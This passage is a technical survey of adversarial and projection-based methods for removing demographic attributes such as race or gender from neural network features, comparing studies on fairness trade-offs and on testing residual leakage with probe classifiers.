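Some researchers do the opposite and train the shared features to predict the attribute, so that the system can adapt to different kinds of speaker. The results are also mixed. Adding an accent classifier helped the worst-recognised accents in one Spanish system but increased errors for every accent in a system with a different architecture. The survey gives no common measure of how much either approach helps, so we can't tell from it which is better.

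*ROMPAR* (2026) applies the adversarial approach to a large speech recognition model for Romanian-accented speech, with separate classifiers for age, dialect and gender. It subtracts the classifiers' losses from the recognition loss, which gives the correct sign for training the encoder but not for training the classifiers.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Demographic parity forces mistakes whenever the positive label is more common in one group, for the same reason that domain-invariant features do under label shift. In the hiring example, even a company that knew exactly who was qualified would have to get at least 30 of its 200 decisions wrong to satisfy parity. Equalised odds does not force any mistakes, because perfectly accurate decisions satisfy it.

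On the Adult dataset, this minimum error explains little of the lost accuracy. About 31% of the men earn more than $50,000. Beutel and colleagues report 16.5% for the women, but their other figures imply about 11%. With a third of the sample female, demographic parity would then force errors on at least about 6.5% of people. That allows an accuracy above 93%, but their network reached only 82.3% even without an adversary. The adversary probably lowered accuracy mostly by removing information from inputs such as occupation, which help to predict income but also reveal gender. An adversary for equalised odds can remove such useful information too.

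In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise people from their faces and to predict features of their eyes, mouth and nose. Its average accuracy over five tests was 84.66%. Using a reversal layer to hide hats and earrings raised the accuracy to 84.74%, while hiding hair lowered it to 84.04%, slightly below that of a network with no attribute training.

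People in this dataset tend to have the same hair across photographs. Given only the hair labels, a simple classifier could tell whether two photographs showed the same person 79.8% of the time, so hiding hair removed information that the main task could use. Dias and colleagues aimed to improve recognition rather than fairness. They don't report how much the results varied between runs. The gain of 0.08 points is too small to be meaningful, and even the loss of 0.62 points needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

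Accuracy measured against biased labels can also exaggerate how much performance is lost, because a network's corrections of the bias count as errors. In the recruitment study, hiding gender helped the network find more of the applicants with the best unbiased scores. A company with only the biased scores could not have measured this improvement.

### Equal features and fair decisions

Critics object that features that hide the attribute can still lead to unfair decisions. Rule 1 satisfies demographic parity but treats equally qualified men and women differently. A company could also satisfy it by hiring the 45 best men and 45 women chosen at random, which would be worse. The label loss discourages this because it includes the women's labels, but the effect is weak if the training data contains few women.

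Parikh and colleagues add that groups may differ in ways that matter for the task. A disease can look different in different populations, so a network trained to remove information about the population may also lose signs it needs for a diagnosis. They argue that features which reveal the group are not unfair in themselves. Making features similar across groups also does not guarantee equal error rates. Lin and colleagues cite a speech recogniser in which partly removing accent information with a non-adversarial method widened the gap in errors between accents.

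Using an adversary that is given the true label answers part of the objection, because it lets the network use real differences in qualification. But this only helps if the labels are right. If past managers rated qualified women as unqualified, equalised odds measured against those ratings preserves the mistake. An adversary for demographic parity can correct it, as the recruitment results suggest. Which adversary to use therefore depends on whether the recorded difference between the groups is real or a product of earlier discrimination, and the training data alone is not enough to tell which.

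Beutel and colleagues accept that hiding the attribute inside the network is stricter than equalising its decisions and may reduce accuracy more. They hide it anyway because methods that adjust decisions afterwards, for example with a different threshold for each group, require every new person's gender or race. A network trained with a reversal layer needs the attribute only during training, and then only for some of the examples. Users of such a network should still measure the gaps between groups in its decisions, on a test set that includes the attribute and labels they have reason to trust.

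## Is the hidden attribute really gone?

By the end of adversarial training, the adversary often does no better than guessing. As with a domain classifier, this doesn't prove that the attribute is gone from the features.

The adversary may be too small to detect the attribute. Suppose two features each take the values 1 and −1, and people belong to group A if the two are equal and to group B if they differ. A linear adversary trained with the usual loss learns to give everyone a probability of one half, but a network with one hidden layer can identify every person's group. The adversary may also be undertrained, since it usually takes only one gradient step per batch.

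The domain classifier's loss may also match that of guessing because the classifier lags behind the changing features. In the two-weight network that circled its saddle point, the loss passed through the value for guessing while the features still separated the domains perfectly.

A better test is to train a new classifier on the frozen features, as Kharuk did with the air-shower network. This classifier is called an attacker, and leakage is its accuracy above chance.

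### An attacker on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on two collections of tweets. One has tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and they used dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. An earlier model had assigned the dialect labels from the author's location and choice of words, so the labels are unusually easy to predict from the text. The other has tweets by 436 people. Annotators had inferred each person's gender and age group from online profiles.

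The network had to predict either a tweet's sentiment, as labeled by its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and user names from the text. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that random guesses of either the task label or the attribute would be right half the time.

The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs 300 numbers. The label predictor and the adversary each had one hidden layer, and a gradient reversal layer with $\lambda=1$ connected the adversary to the encoder. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and trained on the same tweets. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst case for an attacker, because adversarial training was meant to remove the hidden attribute from these same representations.

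For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the attacker's was 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. The table shows attacker accuracy on the development tweets in percent, the share of the leakage that adversarial training removed, and the effect on the main task.

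| Task and attribute | No adversary | With reversal layer | Leakage removed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 59% | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 39% | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 16% | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 22% | 74.7 → 72.5 |

The adversary's final accuracy was within one point of 50% in three of the four cases and within four points in the other, mentions and race. It therefore gave almost no indication of how much information remained.

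One possible explanation is overfitting, where the encoder hides the attribute in its training tweets but not in others. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. These attackers were right 58% to 64% of the time, so the encoder had not hidden the attribute in its training tweets either.

They also combined parts of two encoders, one that leaked a lot and one that leaked little. The attacker scored 67.8% when the recurrent part came from the leakier encoder and the word vectors from the other, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent part. Rare words seem to contribute too. Tweets that at least nine out of ten attackers classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word's vector gets few updates during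 training, so the reversed gradient has little chance to change it.

### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised $\lambda$ to as much as 5, or trained several adversaries at once from different starting weights. The table gives the lowest attacker accuracy, in percent, for each approach.

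| Adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Larger | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Heavier ($\lambda$ of 1.5 or more) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Two to five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

No approach was best for every attribute, and none reduced the attacker's performance to chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of several noisy runs. At $\lambda=5$ the sentiment classifier never learned its task, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained.

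Skewing the data made removal harder. Elazar and Goldberg drew 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class from the other group. They kept the attacker's data balanced so that it could not succeed just by recognising sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. It rose to between 64% and 69% with larger adversaries, but fell to 58.6% with five adversaries.

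*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) found a similar problem in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. After adversarial training, a new classifier could still recover a lot of hidden bias from the frozen sentence features. The paper suggests this may be because the word vectors stayed fixed during training.

### Does the attacker work on other people's text?

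In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues questioned what such attackers learn. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the trained attackers to text from other sources. The table shows attacker accuracy in percent, without and with adversarial training.

| Test data | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets from the same collection | 67.9 / 53.5 | 56.8 / 53.7 |
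| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | 50.9 / 52.6 |
| Another set of tweets | – | 51.6 / 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 / 55.1 | 50.9 / 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 / 50.3 | 50.4 / 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.3 / 48.3 |

The attackers lost most of their accuracy on new text, even when the network they attacked had been trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly learned accidental patterns in one sample. When 28 people judged the author's gender from the tweets that the attackers had classified most confidently, their ratings of tweets by men and by women did not differ significantly.

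This weakens the evidence on gender and age, where all the training tweets came from 436 people. It is not evidence about race, which Barrett and colleagues did not retest. They describe their results as separate from the main claim made in 2018, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

Their test shows only that an attacker's rule for tweets does not work on blogs. A new attacker trained on blog features might find a rule that does, and someone who holds the features and knows the gender of some of the bloggers could train one.

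### Removing directions one at a time

If an adversary is an unreliable guide during training, one alternative is to train the network normally and edit its features afterwards. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection for this purpose. It trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the attribute, then removes from every feature vector its component along $w$:

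$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w .$$

This makes $w\cdot x$ zero for everyone, so the classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. A classifier that uses a different direction may still succeed, so the method trains a new one on the edited vectors and repeats the step until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common group. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension.

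For example, suppose each person has two features. The sign of $m$ gives the task label, and the sign of $p$ gives the group.

| Group | Task label | $(m, p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (1, 1) |
| A | negative | (−1, 3) |
| B | negative | (−1, −1) |
| B | positive | (1, −3) |

If the classifier learns to use only $p$, its weights are $(0,1)$. One round then sets $p$ to zero for everyone and leaves $m$ unchanged, which removes the information about the group and keeps the information about the task label.

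Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Before editing, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of editing, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. The researchers had expected this, since the method only protects against linear classifiers.

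### When the classifier uses the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that methods like domain-adversarial training can fail because a classifier trained to predict an attribute also uses other features correlated with it. They prove that the classifier can use these other features even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

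The table above is such a case. A maximum-margin classifier chooses the boundary that keeps the nearest examples as far away as possible. If it uses $p$ alone, the nearest people are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If it weights both features equally, $w=(1,1)$, everyone is at a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so it chooses these weights over $p$ alone. For the people nearest the original boundary, $m$ and $p$ have the same sign, which is the kind of correlation the proof requires.

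One round of projection along $(1,1)$ then moves the people at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ to the same point, $(0,0)$, although they have different task labels. The others move to $(-2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$, which still reveals their groups. A second round removes the only remaining direction, so no information about the task is left.

Kumar and colleagues also analyze adversarial training by comparing an ideal encoder, which discards the attribute's features, with one that keeps some of them. They prove that the adversary can be equally accurate on both while the second encoder separates the task labels by a wider margin. Under a further assumption, the second encoder also scores better on the combined adversarial objective.

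The proofs rely on strong assumptions:

- The original features are frozen and divide neatly into task features and attribute features.
- The attribute features separate the groups perfectly with a linear boundary.
- Training maximises the margin, and the trainable layer and both classifiers are linear.
- The task features also predict the attribute for the examples nearest the boundary.

In practice, the features of a network with a gradient reversal layer change throughout training, and the adversary is usually nonlinear. The theorem shows that a bad encoder can score better than the ideal one, but not that training will find such an encoder.

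The experiments give the argument some support without relying on these assumptions. Kumar and colleagues applied nullspace projection to classifiers trained not to use the attribute, which a sound method should have left unchanged. On a sentence-pair task where the attribute was the presence of negation words, projection eventually reduced accuracy to chance whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated.

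They also tested adversarial training, searching for the weight that removed most of the attribute. To measure how much a classifier relied on the attribute, they used the score

$$\psi = \left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy on people who break the correlation}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the same people}}\right| .$$

If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on the sentence-pair task but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, adversarial training made no significant difference. In one experiment, it made a clean classifier start to rely on the attribute.

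This score measures whether the label predictor uses the attribute, while an attacker tests whether the attribute can still be recovered from the features. Neither test can replace the other, because the features may contain information that the label predictor doesn't use.

### Making the group averages equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to protect against linear classifiers without training any classifier. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than a constant prediction if and only if every group has the same average feature vector. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual cross-entropy.

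The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average feature vector. For a convex loss, replacing each person's output with their group's average never raises the average loss. If all groups have the same average vector, this replacement gives everyone the same output, so the best constant prediction is at least as good as any linear predictor.

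LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. For two groups, let $\delta$ be the difference between their average vectors, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The edit is

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

Each vector moves only along $\delta$, and the covariance determines how far. The table applies this to the four kinds of people from before. In the balanced case, all four are equally common. In the skewed case, 80% of group A have a positive label and 80% of group B have a negative one.

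| Group | Task label | Original | LEACE, balanced | LEACE, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| A | negative | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| B | negative | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| B | positive | (1, −3) | (1, −1) | (1.6, −1.6) |

In the balanced case, both groups now have the same two vectors in the same proportions, so no attacker can tell the groups apart, and the sign of the first feature still gives the task label.

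In the skewed case, both groups have an average of zero, as the theorem requires, but all four vectors are different, so a small nonlinear network could identify everyone's group. Even the rule "positive first feature means group A" is right 80% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about average convex loss, not accuracy. An attacker trained by logistic regression would give everyone a probability of one half and so appear to be guessing.

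He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this problem is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are correlated. Suppose the groups had the same average within each task label, $M_1$ for positive and $M_0$ for negative. If a share $\pi_A$ of group A and $\pi_B$ of group B have positive labels, the overall averages of the two groups differ by

$$(\pi_A-\pi_B)(M_1-M_0).$$

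If the shares differ, this is zero only when $M_1$ and $M_0$ are equal, which leaves no linear information about the task. A linear method therefore cannot make the averages equal both overall and within each task label without removing the linear task signal.

He and colleagues found the same effect in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attacker with only the features predicted the tube less accurately than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the features still revealed who had a tube. Their modified version, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the task accuracy LEACE lost and leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis.

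LEACE's guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can block all nonlinear attackers without destroying useful information. They point out that features could, in principle, contain an attribute in encrypted form.

### How much leaks from each method

Han, Baldwin and Cohn compared gradient reversal with nullspace projection in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021). They used tweets with the same race labels as Elazar and Goldberg, and skewed the training data so that 80% of each sentiment class came from one group. They kept the encoder, a network called DeepMoji that was pretrained to predict emojis, fixed and added two trainable layers. They then trained a linear attacker to predict race from the last hidden layer or from the network's output. The table gives percentages averaged over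 ten runs on balanced test data.

| Method | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output | Sentiment accuracy | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 31.8 |
| Gradient reversal | 84.3 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 13.0 |
| Nullspace projection | 66.6 | 66.2 | 68.5 | 25.1 |

Gradient reversal hardly changed what a linear attacker could read from the hidden layer, but it made the final decisions much fairer and more accurate. Nullspace projection removed far more of that information from the hidden layer, but it had less effect on the decisions and lowered accuracy. It has an advantage on the hidden layer because it works directly against linear classifiers.

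The fixed encoder, which Han and colleagues blame for the leakage, can't fully explain it, because nullspace projection also left the encoder unchanged and removed much more from the hidden layer. Another possible cause is that the adversary was undertrained, since its learning rate was a tenth of the main network's. Han and colleagues also tried three adversaries with a penalty that made them use different information. This narrowed the gap in true positive rates to 8.4 points, but the hidden-layer attacker still reached 84.5%.

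Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with nullspace projection, but not with gradient reversal. On short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small change to the features, while nullspace projection did not. After LEACE, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited features raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Decisions based on features can therefore still be unequal even when a linear classifier can't predict gender from those features.

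Nonlinear attackers recover much more of the hidden attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained several kinds of nonlinear attackers and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. The methods they compared included nullspace projection and an adversarial method. With BERT fine-tuned for the main task, the best earlier method left attackers' accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance on three datasets.

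Their own method, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains an encoder to reduce a kernel measure of dependence between the features and the attribute. With a suitable kernel, the measure is zero only if the two are statistically independent. Obliviator brought the attackers close to chance, which is strong evidence that it works against those attackers but not a guarantee that it works against every attacker. The drop in task accuracy depended on the network that produced the features, and was smaller with larger language models than with BERT.

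### Vectors that leave a language model

Leakage also matters when an organisation stores feature vectors or shares them. A hospital might restrict access to patients' notes but keep vectors computed from them for search or auditing. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this risk with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they trained to summarise hospital stays. The hidden attribute was the patient's recorded race, in five equally common groups, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

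Liu and colleagues considered two vectors that a system built on a language model might export. One is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before it starts writing. The other is the average of its states over the whole prompt. A gradient reversal layer connected the last-token vector to a linear adversary, and training changed only a small set of added weights. They then trained a linear and a nonlinear attacker on the frozen vectors.

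| Model and vector | Linear attacker | Nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, trained without reversal | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| Last token, trained with reversal | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| Average of one late layer, trained with reversal | 32.2% | 27.0% |

The reversal layer reduced the accuracy of predicting the hidden attribute from the last-token vector to about chance, but this vector had leaked little to begin with. The improvement is small compared with the margin of error, which is about 1.6 points either way with 2,500 test patients. Removing principal components from the stored vectors, with no adversarial training, gave similar results of 20.5% and 21.2%.

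The result for the averaged vector is clearer, because it leaked far more information about the hidden attribute even though the neighbouring representation seemed clean. Attaching the adversary to the averaged vector instead didn't stop the leak, and at the best setting the linear attacker still identified the attribute correctly 30.8% of the time on validation data.

The result also depended on when training stopped. The good result came after 1,200 steps, at a checkpoint chosen using separate patients. By step 2,000, both attackers were back at about 23%. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5 made the summaries much worse without reducing the leakage at that point.

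The summaries also revealed race. A classifier that read them identified race correctly 29.9% of the time, about the same as for summaries written by doctors (29.8%). Cleaning one vector of information about race did not remove the clues to race that belong in an accurate account of the patient's stay.

### What a sound test requires

The test should use the exact vector that the organisation will store, share or base decisions on, taken from the final version of the network. If several vectors will leave the system, each needs its own test, and so does the combination if one recipient will get them all.

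The tester should train the attacker from scratch on frozen features and test it on people who appear in neither its training data nor the data used for removal. If the test reuses people from either set, the attacker may succeed by recognising individuals. To check whether the attribute also leaks in data from another source, the tester should apply the existing attacker to that data and also train a new one on labelled examples from it.

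Several kinds of attacker are necessary, including some larger than the adversary. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) tested linear adversaries against nonlinear attackers and vice versa, which helps to show whether the features hide the attribute only from the type of classifier they were trained against. The result to report is the highest accuracy among the attackers, with each attacker's settings chosen on validation data.

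Two controls make a low score easier to interpret. The same attackers should succeed on the original features, since an attacker that fails there is too weak to test anything. They should fail when the attribute labels are shuffled at random, because success on shuffled labels would point to a flaw in the test. Barrett and colleagues ran this second check.

If the task label and the attribute are correlated, the tester should measure leakage separately within each task label, with balanced groups. An attacker's accuracy on the whole population might come only from predicting the task label, or be near chance even though the attribute can still be predicted within each class.

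The test set must also be large enough to detect a small leak. With two equally common groups and 10,000 test examples, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so an accuracy of 50.5% is consistent with no leakage or with a leak of more than a point. Several runs with different starting weights are necessary here too.

A leakage test does not replace measuring the gaps in decisions between groups, because features that leak heavily can come with fairer decisions than features that leak less, as in the experiment by Han and colleagues. Even a careful test shows only that the attackers it used failed, so anyone who relies on it to protect people's data should repeat it when stronger attackers become available.
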